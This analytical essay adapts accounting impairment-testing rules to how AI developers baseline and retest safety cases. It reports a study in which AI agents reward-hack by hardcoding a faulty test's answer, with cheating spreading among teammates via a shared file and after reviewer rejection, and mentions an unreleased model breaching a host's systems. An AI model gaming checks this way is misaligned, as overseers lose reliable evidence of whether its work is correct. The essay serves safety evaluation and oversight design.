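Shielding occurs when a part fails but the whole passes. In AI systems, the whole can also fail when its parts pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

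Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests contained a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed, stop and report the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer.

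Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These agents all used GPT-5.6 Luna, but other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. When Vaid added one to the file, the cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

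A developer who had tested these agents one at a time could have recorded a low rate of cheating, then approved a team with the same weights that cheated most of the time. Team size alone does not seem to explain the difference, because agents in teams of 256 with an empty file hardly ever cheated (2 of 159). The cheating depended on the work agents could see, so a test of the whole deployment has to include any shared files, chats or memory.

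The experiments also show that a safeguard can pass its own test and still give limited protection. In one, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too, which a developer testing only the reviewer would have missed.

The result does not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents each, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The study is strong evidence that a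 developer cannot assume a result for one agent will hold for a team, but much weaker evidence of how often real teams misbehave.

### Testing the claims before the whole

IAS 36's rule on the order of testing would help with both problems. If an asset inside a unit with goodwill shows signs of a loss, the company tests that asset and records any loss before testing the unit. The same applies to a unit within a group of units.

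The order of testing can change the result. Suppose a unit has a carrying amount of 1,000, including 100 of goodwill and a machine at 200 that the company will soon replace and sell for 120. The unit's recoverable amount is 950. If the company tests the machine first, it writes off 80, which lowers the unit's carrying amount to 920, and the unit passes with its goodwill intact. If it tests the unit first, it finds a loss of 50 and charges all of it to the goodwill instead of the machine, which stays at 200.

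The natural parts of a safety case are its individual claims. A developer should test each claim against its own limit, record every failure, and only then judge the case as a whole. The developer should not copy the treatment of the damaged machine, where the accounts show no loss on the machine if the line passes.

How much one failure matters depends on the structure of the argument. In Goemans and colleagues' cyber case, the developer has to rule out every route to harm, so one failed claim breaks the argument. Where two safeguards protect against the same harm, a case may survive the failure of one, but with a smaller margin.

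The developer still needs the second stage, because claims that pass separately can fail in combination. Goemans and colleagues note that a full safety case has to show that the total risk is acceptable as well as each part. If ten routes each contribute 15 per cent of the risk that the decision-maker will accept, none looks alarming alone, but together they come to 150 per cent of the limit. Separate tests can also miss interactions. The agents in Vaid's teams influenced each other, which no test of a single agent would have measured.

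Safeguards that serve several products are hard to divide among them. Companies have a similar difficulty with a head office, which supports every unit but earns nothing itself. If a company cannot reasonably assign part of the head office to a unit, it tests the unit without the head office, then tests the smallest group of units to which it can assign a share, with that share included. A developer might have one team that investigates suspicious accounts across five products. If it counts the whole team in each product's safety case, it counts the same people five times. It would do better to test each product without the team, then test all five together with the team counted once.

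Testing every claim costs more than running one overall test, an objection also raised against the IASB's proposal. A developer can reduce the cost by testing only the claims that the top claim depends on. A claim that can be dropped without weakening the argument probably did not belong in the safety case.

### What the baseline should contain

The second step is to record the baseline. A score alone would be little use a year later, because the developer could not tell whether a different result came from a change in the system or in the test. The table lists eight entries to record for each claim, with an invented example about cyberattacks.

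| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant does not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Limit | The claim fails if the assistant solves 20 of the 50 practice tasks |
| Result | An average of 14 tasks over ten runs, with a range of 12 to 16 |
| Margin | 6 tasks from the average, or 4 from the best run |
| Test method | The exact tasks, 5 million tokens per attempt, three submissions allowed, safeguards off |
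| Configuration | The exact model version, system prompt, tools, filters and permissions |
| Assumptions about users | Business customers with confirmed identities; a person approves each action outside the test environment |
| Date | The day of the test and the day of approval |

The margin should have its own line in the record because a pass alone doesn't show whether the margin has shrunk. If the assistant solves 14 tasks one year and 18 the next, it passes both times, but the margin falls from 6 tasks to 2. The margin also has to cover what the evaluators do not know. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious limits partly because attackers may have better techniques or training data than the evaluators. In the example, the developer should use the margin of 4, since an attacker can run the assistant many times and keep the best result.

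Much of this list overlaps with the STREAM reporting standard, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers published reports of tests for chemical and biological abilities, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields. Among other things, a developer should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results.

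The details of the method matter because developers adapt published tests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that, for its o3 report, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a test of laboratory protocols with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Someone who later ran the original version on an updated model might get a higher score because the test was easier and wrongly conclude that the model was more capable.

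Vaid's experiments show why the baseline has to record the exact wording of an agent's instructions. In the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's work, 33 per cent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which told them that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not given it. A baseline that recorded only "standard instructions" would have omitted the main cause of the cheating.

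STREAM also asks the developer to say in advance what results would prove its conclusions wrong, and to predict how the model will perform in the near future. Accountants would recognise both as protection against hindsight. At the next test, the reviewer could compare the result with both the prediction and the limit. If the system had improved much faster than the developer expected, the reviewer would have reason to doubt the developer's other forecasts, even if every claim passed.

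A full baseline could help an attacker, for instance by showing which requests the filters miss. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. The same body could enter the baseline in the kind of registry that Lee and colleagues describe, so that the developer could not quietly revise it later. These steps would not ensure that the test is good. STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a developer could meet it by clearly describing a poor test.

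### A starting figure without a purchase

A company records goodwill when it buys another business. If it pays 500 for a business whose separately identified assets, less its debts, are worth 400, it records goodwill of 100. The buyer may have overpaid, but an auditor can check the price against the contract and the bank records. The price also comes from a negotiation in which the buyer wanted to pay less and the seller wanted more.

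International accounting rules do not let a company record goodwill it has built up itself, such as customer loyalty earned over thirty years, because there is no purchase price to value it by. A safety case is more like this kind of goodwill than the purchased kind. The developer writes the claims, usually chooses the tests and often proposes the limits. When the decision-maker accepts the case, no outsider has paid a price that shows what they think the claims are worth.

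A bad starting figure also does more damage in a safety case than in accounting. If a buyer overpays, the carrying amount starts too high, which makes a later write-down more likely, so the error tends to come out unless headroom elsewhere shields it. Setting a safety limit too generously makes later tests less likely to fail, so the developer may reapprove the mistaken limit every year.

A regulator can replace only part of what the purchase provides. It could require the developer to fix the limits before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose a limit the system has already met. It could also have an independent reviewer repeat a sample of the tests before approval and enter both sets of results in the baseline. If the developer's average was 14 tasks and the reviewer's was 17, it would be more cautious to start from 17, which halves the margin on the average from 6 tasks to 3. The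 limit of 20 tasks would still rest on judgement, because nobody buys or sells the risk that an AI system poses to the public, so there is no market price to check it against.

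## Deciding when to test again

Once the baseline is on record, the developer has to decide how long to rely on it. Companies test goodwill on a fixed date every year, and sooner if they see signs of a loss.

### A fixed date and a list of warning signs

The IASB lets a company choose any time of year for a unit's goodwill test, provided it tests that unit at the same time every year. Otherwise a company could test in January of one year and December of the next, with 23 months between two "annual" tests, or wait for a month when markets were high. Different units can have different dates, which spreads the work. A company that acquires goodwill during the year must test the receiving unit before that year ends.

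The yearly test also covers some other intangible assets, including those not yet available for use, such as unfinished software. The IASB included these because a company is less certain to earn back an asset's cost before the asset is ready. AI developers have a similar problem with unreleased models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A testing timetable that started on release day would have left that model out, so the developer should start the timetable at the first internal use.

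Most other assets have no yearly test. At the end of each reporting period, the company looks for signs of a loss and estimates the recoverable amount only if it finds one. It must consider at least whether:

- the asset's value has fallen much more than age and normal use would explain;
- technology, markets, the economy or the law have changed to the company's disadvantage, or soon will;
- interest rates have risen enough to cut the asset's value in use materially;
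- the stock market values the whole company at less than the carrying amount of its net assets;
- the asset has suffered damage or become obsolete;
- the company has changed how it uses the asset, or plans to, in a harmful way, such as leaving it idle;
- internal reports show that the asset performs worse than expected, for instance because it costs far more to run than the company budgeted.

Several of these signs have a counterpart in a deployed AI system. A safeguard that has stopped working resembles a damaged machine, and a new tool or group of users is a change in how the developer uses the asset. The stock-market sign is useful because it reflects the opinion of outsiders whom the managers do not control. In a safety case, the equivalent might be an outside evaluator who gets a higher score from the system than the baseline. But all the accounting signs concern a loss of value, so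 a developer with an inability argument has to add signs of rising ability to the list.

The EU already has a list of this kind for AI, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider that signs up to this voluntary code writes a Model Report, which explains why a model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The examples include:

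- a material change in the model's abilities, perhaps from further training, new tools or more computing at run time;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- much better test methods, or evidence that the old tests were misleading;
- any condition that the provider itself named in advance as one that would invalidate its explanation.

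These examples cover every kind of drift except the fifth, falling prices, which a provider could include among its own conditions. Those conditions are the most valuable trigger because the provider has to say, before release, what would prove it wrong. If a provider deliberately makes a change that triggers an update, it must also finish the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market.

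Triggers work only if somebody notices the change and judges it to be material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, and a provider with the same expectation today might see no reason for a new assessment. A developer can rely less on judgement by making some triggers automatic, such as any new model version, any new permission to act, or any doubling of the token limit. It still needs to test on a fixed date to catch changes that nobody notices.

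### Reusing an old result

A company can sometimes avoid the work of a new estimate. The IASB allows it to use its last detailed calculation of a goodwill unit's recoverable amount again if it meets three conditions:

1. The unit's assets and liabilities have not changed significantly since that calculation.
2. The recoverable amount was then above the carrying amount by a substantial margin.
3. The company has analysed what has happened since, and the chance that a new estimate would fall below the carrying amount is remote.

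A company needs all three, so a large margin is never enough. In a safety case it would be an even weaker reason to skip a test. When a business loses its headroom, its monthly figures usually show signs such as lost customers or higher costs, but an AI system can become more capable because a user has built better scaffolding on a private computer, and the developer's records might not show it.

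The old margin may also have been wrong. In an inability argument, a large margin means a low score, and careless testing produces low scores too. In October 2024, Anthropic reported in the public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts). It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. If so, the measured margin is an upper bound, and the true margin could be much smaller.

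A change of method can use up a margin at once. McFadyen and colleagues found a 17.3-point rise when they allowed repeated submissions. On a test of 50 tasks, that would be almost nine tasks, more than twice the margin of four in the earlier baseline example.

The EU code is more lenient than the accounting standard. The European Commission asks for an updated Model Report at least every six months on each provider's most capable models, but a provider may skip the update if any one of these is true:

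- the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the provider will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the provider has identified.

The first of these exceptions is somewhat circular, because a provider often cannot know that a model's abilities are unchanged until it has tested them. The exceptions apply only to the six-month date, so a provider that learns of a serious problem must still update the report.

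OpenAI describes the same duty more loosely. It promises to decide every six months whether to update the report, and says no update is needed if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. Its version of this exception omits the model's tendencies and access to tools. The document is a public summary of a fuller framework, which may be stricter.

A developer that wants to save money could rerun a small random sample of the old tasks with the best current methods. This costs much less than a full test and, unlike skipping the test, produces some new evidence.

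### What American companies did with an easier check

A 2011 change to American accounting rules provides a natural experiment in letting managers decide whether a full test is necessary. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules, introduced an optional "step zero" for goodwill. Managers consider general evidence, such as the economy, the company's performance and any lasting fall in its share price. If they conclude that a unit's fair value is more likely than not above its carrying amount, they do not have to calculate the fair value.

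The board wanted to spare companies the cost of a full calculation when a loss was unlikely. KPMG and the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warned at the time that companies might report losses later as a result.

In *Step Zero*, Adame, Lem and Mookerjee (2025) read the goodwill notes in American companies' annual reports for financial years ending between July 2011 and December 2019. Their sample has 9,290 company-years from 2,320 companies, and includes only years in which goodwill made up at least 5 per cent of the company's assets and the company reported no loss on it. The share of companies that relied on the qualitative check alone rose from 15 per cent in 2011 to 34 per cent in 2019.

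To judge when a full test was probably necessary, the researchers compared each company's goodwill with the gap between its stock-market value and the book value of its equity. Suppose that investors value a company at 550 and its equity has a book value of 500, including goodwill of 100. The gap of 50 is smaller than the goodwill, so the researchers say the company has no market value cushion. It may not have suffered a loss, but its managers should probably do the full test. Managers relied on the qualitative check anyway in 17 per cent of such cases, and this share rose from 11 per cent in 2011 to 24 per cent in 2019.

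Adame and colleagues then looked at which companies reported losses over the following four years:

- Among companies with a cushion, those that used the qualitative check were less likely to report a later loss than those that had done the full test. Their managers seem to have skipped the calculation because they had good reason to think it unnecessary.
- Among companies without a cushion, this difference was much weaker, and it disappeared over four years.
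- Some companies without a cushion also had a motive to delay, such as a coming share issue, and weak monitoring by auditors or analysts. In this group, those that used the qualitative check were more likely to report a later loss.

The researchers conclude that most managers appear to use the option properly but that some use it to delay bad news. They estimate that strategic use occurred in about 6 per cent of the cases where managers relied on the check although a full test seemed necessary, and that it delayed $49 billion of losses in their sample. The evidence is indirect because nobody observed the managers' intentions. A loss in 2018 may have come from an event after an honest check in 2016, though the comparison with companies that did the full test makes this less likely to explain the whole pattern.

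The conditions associated with misuse of the qualitative check are also common in AI development. Developers often have a product launch or fundraising ahead of them, and few outsiders can repeat their tests. A regulator that allowed a qualitative check could withdraw the option whenever outside evidence suggested a thin margin, much as the researchers used the stock market as outside evidence.

It could also limit how often a developer skips the full test. In the study, 77 per cent of managers relied on the qualitative check for at most three years in a row. Three years without a full test may be tolerable for goodwill, but it is a long time for an AI system.

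Investors reacted more negatively to an unexpected loss if the company had relied on the qualitative check the year before, apparently because they had taken the check as a sign that no loss was coming. Customers could misread a renewed AI approval in the same way, so the developer should state whether it ran new tests or only reviewed old ones. American companies do not have to reveal which method they used, and Adame and colleagues left out 3,329 company-years because they could not tell which it was.

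Skipping the full calculation may also save less than it appears to. About 16 per cent of companies did the calculation every time, and the researchers found no evidence that they paid higher audit fees or took longer to publish their accounts. These companies already tended to track goodwill in smaller units. An AI developer that keeps a separate baseline for each claim may also have done much of the work for a full test already.

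### How long a breach can go unnoticed

Suppose that a system crosses a limit in its safety case and stays over it until somebody finds out. The expected delay depends on the time between tests, *T*, and the chance that a test misses the breach, *b*:

expected delay = T × (1/2 + b/(1 − b))

The first part is the wait for the next test, which averages half an interval if the breach is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests. The second part is the delay from misses, each of which adds a full interval. With *b* at 0.3, the first test after the breach misses 300 of every 1,000 breaches, the second misses 90 of those, and the third misses 27. Including later tests, the misses total about 429, or 0.43 of an interval per breach. In general, misses add *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = *b*/(1 − *b*) intervals per breach.

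The table gives the expected delay in months.

| Chance that a test misses the breach | Yearly tests | Six-monthly tests | Quarterly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 8.5 |

If a developer did a full test only every third year and its qualitative checks in between found nothing, the expected delay would be 33 months with *b* at 0.3.

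The formula may be too optimistic because it assumes that breaches are equally likely to begin at any time. A developer that knows the test date could make its riskiest changes just afterwards. A breach that begins right after a test lasts T/(1 − *b*) on average, or about 17 months with yearly tests and *b* at 0.3. Unannounced tests between the fixed dates would make such timing harder.

The other main assumption is that each test has an independent chance of finding the breach. But a test that fails to draw out an ability this year will probably fail again next year if the evaluators use the same method. Suppose a method can never detect 30 per cent of breaches and always detects the rest. Moving from yearly to quarterly tests would cut the average delay for the detectable breaches from 6 months to 1.5, but the others would stay hidden until the evaluators changed the method. A developer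 therefore needs to vary its test methods as well as repeat its tests.

The formula also applies only to lasting breaches. A fault that lasts one week, slightly longer than the GPT-4o episode, has about a 2 per cent chance of overlapping a yearly test and an 8 per cent chance of overlapping a quarterly one. Only continuous monitoring or a trigger is likely to catch it.

Good triggers can make up for a long interval. If *b* is 0.3 and triggers catch three-quarters of breaches immediately, yearly testing has the same average delay as quarterly testing without triggers. This assumes the remaining breaches are no harder for the yearly test to find. That is optimistic, because a breach that sets off no trigger may well be harder to detect by any means.

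Testing more often can also make each test worse. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic said it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved their quality, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. By the formula, the longer interval finds breaches sooner only if the rushed tests are very poor. If quarterly tests miss half of all breaches, six-monthly tests do better only if they miss fewer than a fifth. If quarterly tests miss 30 per cent, even perfect six-monthly tests take slightly longer to find a breach, at 3.0 months compared with 2.8. But when misses are not independent, better methods help more than the formula suggests, which strengthens the case for a longer interval.

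### Matching the interval to the margin

The formula gives the delay after a breach. A developer would prefer to test before one happens, which suggests a second rule:

time between tests < margin ÷ fastest plausible drift

The margin in the baseline example was four tasks. If the system's score could plausibly rise by one task a month, the developer should test again within four months. If the developer needs a month to run the tests and act on the results, it should start within three. A larger margin can justify a longer interval, but only if the developer has evidence about the speed of drift.

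Some drift comes in jumps. Wei and colleagues' attacker achieved a relative gain of more than 40 per cent with eight hours of computing. In this example, a 40 per cent gain would raise the average from 14 tasks to almost 20 and the best run past the limit of 20. The developer could not anticipate such a jump with any practical testing timetable, so it should subtract the largest plausible jump from the margin before dividing. If nothing is left, the developer needs a stronger safeguard, because more frequent tests will not help.

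Both numbers in the rule are hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a buffer for sixfold scaling of its models. In October 2024 the company reported that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions in future. The European Commission's code requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in ability, weak testing and failing safeguards, but the six-month interval is the same whatever the size of the margin.

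Srivastava and Sah (2026) generalise this idea in *The AI Evaluability Gap*. They argue that evidence becomes less reliable over time even if the system stays the same, because the users, markets and rules around it change. They say an organisation should therefore schedule tests by the measured rate at which its evidence decays rather than by "calendar convention".

They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence *E* justifies a decision *D*, such as keeping a system in use. The organisation fixes a threshold τ in advance and acts only while confidence is above it. As an illustration, they let confidence shrink exponentially from its starting value:

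Conf(D | E(t)) ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the date of the evidence and λ is the decay rate. Approval therefore expires after ln(Conf₀/τ)/λ. If the starting confidence, Conf₀, is 0.95 and the threshold, τ, is 0.80, approval lasts about 17 months when λ is 0.01 a month and a little over 3 months when λ is 0.05. Srivastava and Sah suggest that a simple classifier in a stable setting might need a new decision only after years, while an AI agent in a changing market might need one within weeks.

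They note that evidence often decays suddenly, for example when a competitor releases a new system, and they do not claim that it follows this curve. They leave the measurement of confidence to future work. A developer needs several rounds of tests to estimate λ, so the proposal is least useful in a system's first year, when prices for a given level of performance fall fastest.

Different kinds of evidence in a safety case should have different expiry dates. Evidence that a filter stops known jailbreaks might be out of date within weeks, while evidence about the design of an identity check could last much longer. Accounting rules let companies test different units on different dates, and the same approach would let developers renew each kind of evidence on its own schedule.

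A regulator should not schedule tests by the estimated rate of decay alone. A developer that reported slow decay would then get a longer interval, much as a manager who is confident that goodwill is unimpaired can skip the calculation. It would be safer to let the estimate bring a test forward but never delay it past a fixed latest date.

Srivastava and Sah's work also suggests a check on such estimates. They compare two organisations that both report 95 per cent confidence, but one is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 65 per cent. A regulator could tell which kind of developer it was dealing with by ordering full tests in a random sample of cases where the developer had judged a breach unlikely.

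### The schedules that AI companies follow now

AI companies already have review timetables, but some timetables apply to the company's policy and others to its models. A policy review checks whether the company has suitable rules and has followed them. It is like an auditor checking that a company used its approved valuation method, which is useful but does not produce a new valuation.

The table separates the two. It draws on the EU code, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, and the governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May. OpenAI uses that framework to comply with both the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

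| Schedule | Subject | Longest interval | Earlier triggers | Readers | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission code: Model Report | Model | Six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes in the model, its use or the tests; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary; add safeguards; assess again |
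| European Commission code: framework assessment | Policy | 12 months | Signs that the policy is inadequate or that the provider is not following it | The AI Office, for any updated framework | Correct the failures; update the policy |
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Models | Six months | A significantly more capable public model; a significantly riskier internal one | The board, an oversight trust and staff; the public, with redactions | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
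| Anthropic: compliance review | Policy | About a year | None stated | An outside reviewer carries it out | None stated |
| OpenAI: Model Report | Model | A decision every six months on whether to update | Material change in ability; riskier use; a serious incident | The AI Office, under the EU code | No deployment without more safeguards if the remaining risk is too high |
| OpenAI: framework assessment (SB 53 and EU code) | Policy | 12 months | Changes in law, capabilities, safeguards or industry standards; incidents elsewhere | Two board-level bodies and the public, for material updates | Update the policy; correct failures under the EU code |

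Only the policy reviews follow a yearly schedule, the closest match to annual impairment testing. Anthropic states that its yearly outside review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes". The company could therefore pass in a year when one of its models had become much more dangerous, provided it had published its reports on time. Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so reviewers may have to judge a year's conduct against several sets of rules.

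Even the schedules for models do not guarantee new tests. Under the European Commission's code, a provider need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Anthropic's policy requires evaluation results for every model that a Risk Report covers but sets no maximum age for them. Readers of either kind of report should therefore check the date of each test as well as the date of the report.

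The EU's six-month duty applies only to a provider's most capable models on the market, so it can lapse for a model once the provider releases a better one, even if millions still use the old one. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models, which is closer to how accountants test goodwill for as long as it remains on the books.

Companies also test around releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) committed the company to measuring the most dangerous abilities during each covered deployment. OpenAI planned to rely on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases and to check them with "periodic deeper dives". According to Axios, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after finding that a coming system called Astra may have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Google DeepMind has also promised to keep reviewing its safety cases after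 release.

Outsiders have more power over some of these schedules than others. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission was due to gain powers to request information, examine models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in some cases, mainly when the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic's oversight trust can also ask for a review at any other time.

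The deadlines for updating a safety case after a trigger are vague. Under the European Commission's code, a provider must report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and in a serious cybersecurity breach within five. But it only has to finish the updated Model Report in a "reasonable" time, unless the trigger was its own deliberate change to the model. A provider could therefore report an incident promptly and leave the old safety argument in place for months. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish a new analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A regulator could set the same limit for re-certification after any trigger, and let the approval lapse if the developer missed it.

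## Measuring the current position, and who does the measuring

A test done on time can still give the wrong result if the developer measures the wrong thing or measures it badly. Companies have the same problem when they test goodwill, because the result usually depends on their own managers' estimates.

### Choosing between two results

Because IAS 36 uses the higher of two values, a unit can pass if only one of them is high enough. If a company has no basis for a reliable estimate of the market price, the IASB lets it rely on value in use alone. A safety review should instead pass the system only if both results are acceptable, and it should not count a missing result as a pass.

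Suppose a safety case sets a limit of 10 per cent on the share of dangerous tasks that a system can complete. The developer's team measures 8 per cent and an outside team measures 13 per cent. Under the accounting model, the developer could use the more favourable figure and pass, but a safety review should use the 13 per cent figure.

Caution is one reason for this, but the higher score is also likely to be better evidence. A tester who gets the system to complete a task has shown that it can, while one who fails may have written poor prompts or stopped too early. Similarly, one successful attack proves that a safeguard has a gap, but even a hundred failed attacks do not rule one out.

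The rule is biased because luck affects every test. If the system's true rate is 8 per cent and each test has 200 tasks, the higher of two results will average about 9 per cent, and the highest of ten about 11 per cent. A system well within its limit could fail simply because enough people tested it. A developer has more reason to make the opposite mistake and report only the lowest of ten results, which would average about 5 per cent.

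(The accounting rule has a similar bias in the company's favour. If a unit is truly worth 1,000 on both measures, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 100, the higher estimate will average about 1,056.)

The developer should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and report all of them. The rule should cover only credible results. A result is credible if the testers used the right configuration, followed a method agreed beforehand and recorded enough detail for another team to repeat the work. Sometimes there is a good reason to reject a bad result, for example if the answers were in the model's training data. An outside reviewer should make that decision and record the reason, because a developer will find it easier to see faults in a test that its system failed than in one it passed.

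### Current condition and future improvements

The next choice is which version of the asset or system to measure. When a company estimates value in use, the IASB requires it to forecast cash flows for the asset in its current condition. The forecast must include the cost of ordinary maintenance but exclude the effects of improving the asset and of any reorganisation to which the company has not yet committed itself.

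Suppose a factory has a carrying amount of 1,000 and, as it stands, would produce cash flows with a present value of 900. Its managers plan an extension that would cost 150 and bring in another 300, both in present value, which would raise the value in use to 1,050. The company must ignore the plan, so if the market price is no higher than 900, it records a loss of 100.

In April 2026, the IASB tentatively decided to remove this exclusion, with nine of 13 members in favour (IASB, 2026). Under the change, a company could count an improvement if the asset has the "current potential" for it and the forecasts meet the standard's other requirements. The factory in the example would probably meet both conditions.

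The main argument for the change is that it would reduce costs. Managers currently have to adjust their ordinary budgets to exclude improvements, and it can be hard to tell spending that maintains an asset from spending that expands it. Many commenters disagreed with the proposal, and many of these critics expected it to require more judgement and make managers more optimistic. Some said that companies already recognise goodwill losses too late and that the change could make the delay worse.

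The IASB's staff gave two replies in July 2026. First, managers must already base their forecasts on reasonable and supportable assumptions. Second, the recoverable amount is the higher of two figures, and one of them, the market price, already includes the potential for improvement if buyers would pay for it.

The second reply does not cover the most worrying case, in which managers believe in a plan but buyers do not. Only the first reply offers any protection there. If buyers would pay for the factory's extension, the change makes little difference. IASB's *Restructuring and asset enhancement cash flows* (2025) reports that critics had asked for more safeguards, including a minimum probability for each plan, a limit to the next five years or so, and disclosure of the uncommitted plans in the forecast. The staff thought that thresholds would introduce further judgements and that separate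 disclosure would cancel the savings. The board added none of these safeguards.

### What users could add to an AI system

An AI developer has to make a similar choice when it retests a system. It could test only the tools and settings that exist today, or also those that users could soon add.

Excluding improvements makes an impairment test stricter, because improvements raise an asset's value. The same exclusion would make a test of an inability argument more lenient, because improvements to a model raise the risk. Wei and colleagues' attacker substantially improved a model with the equivalent of only eight hours on one chip. A developer that tested the model "in its current condition" would have missed a gain available to anyone with a copy.

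The proposed idea of current potential is more useful here. IASB's *Restructuring and enhancement cash flows* (2026) illustrates it with a production facility that includes an unused warehouse. The company already owns the warehouse and has the permits to develop it, the project is financially feasible, and managers have approved the budget, so the company may count the expected cash flows. The managers are also considering buying the land next door, but they have no permits for it and do not yet know whether the plan is financially feasible.

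The staff decided against publishing this example, partly because some of the people they consulted found it too simple, and real cases depend heavily on their facts. It still suggests a workable question for AI, which is whether the people who might misuse the system already have what they need to improve it. The table gives proposed answers for common cases.

| Possible change | Include it in the retest? |
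|---|---|
| Better prompts, public scaffolding and common tools | Yes, because users can add them at once |
| More computing for each task | Yes, up to the amount a plausible attacker could afford before the next test |
| Fine-tuning by users | Yes, if the developer offers it or has released the weights |
| A tool that the developer plans to release before the next test | Yes, or test again before releasing it |
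| A method that nobody has yet found | No, but leave a margin for it |
| A safeguard that the developer plans to add | No, until it works in the deployed system |

The last row keeps the old accounting rule that a company may not count the benefits of an improvement until it has spent the money. Likewise, a developer should not lower its risk estimate because a better filter is due in the spring. The safety rule should be even stricter than the accounting one. A company may include the expected savings from a reorganisation in its forecast once it is committed to the plan, but a developer should not count a filter it has only committed to, because the commitment doesn't stop any attacks.

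The IASB also limits how optimistic companies can be about later years. Forecasts based on budgets normally cover no more than five years. After that, the company must usually assume steady or declining growth, at a rate no higher than the long-term average for its products, industry or country. Managers must give more weight to outside evidence than to their own, and they must examine why earlier forecasts differed from actual results.

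An AI developer could adopt the last two requirements unchanged. It needs to reverse the limit on growth, because its optimistic forecast is that dangerous abilities will rise slowly. It should therefore assume that these abilities will rise at least as fast as their past average, unless it can justify a lower rate.

### How far chance can affect a score

Even when the developer has chosen the right configuration, its score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the test. Suppose a system completes 16 of 200 dangerous tasks, or 8 per cent. Those 200 are a sample from a much larger set of tasks an attacker might try, and another sample of 200 might have given 6 or 11 per cent.

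A confidence interval shows how large this effect could be. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh tasks and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, includes every possible true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. For a true rate *p* and a test of *n* tasks, the observed rate will usually fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where one standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The interval contains all values of *p* for which the observed rate, *p̂*, meets this condition:

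|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval, with *z* = 1.96:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 16 successes in 200 tasks, the interval is 8.8 per cent plus or minus 3.8 points, or 5.0 to 12.6 per cent. As a check on the upper end, a true rate of 12.6 per cent would give a standard error of about 2.35 points, and 1.96 standard errors would be 4.6 points, which is the distance from 12.6 per cent down to the observed rate of 8 per cent.

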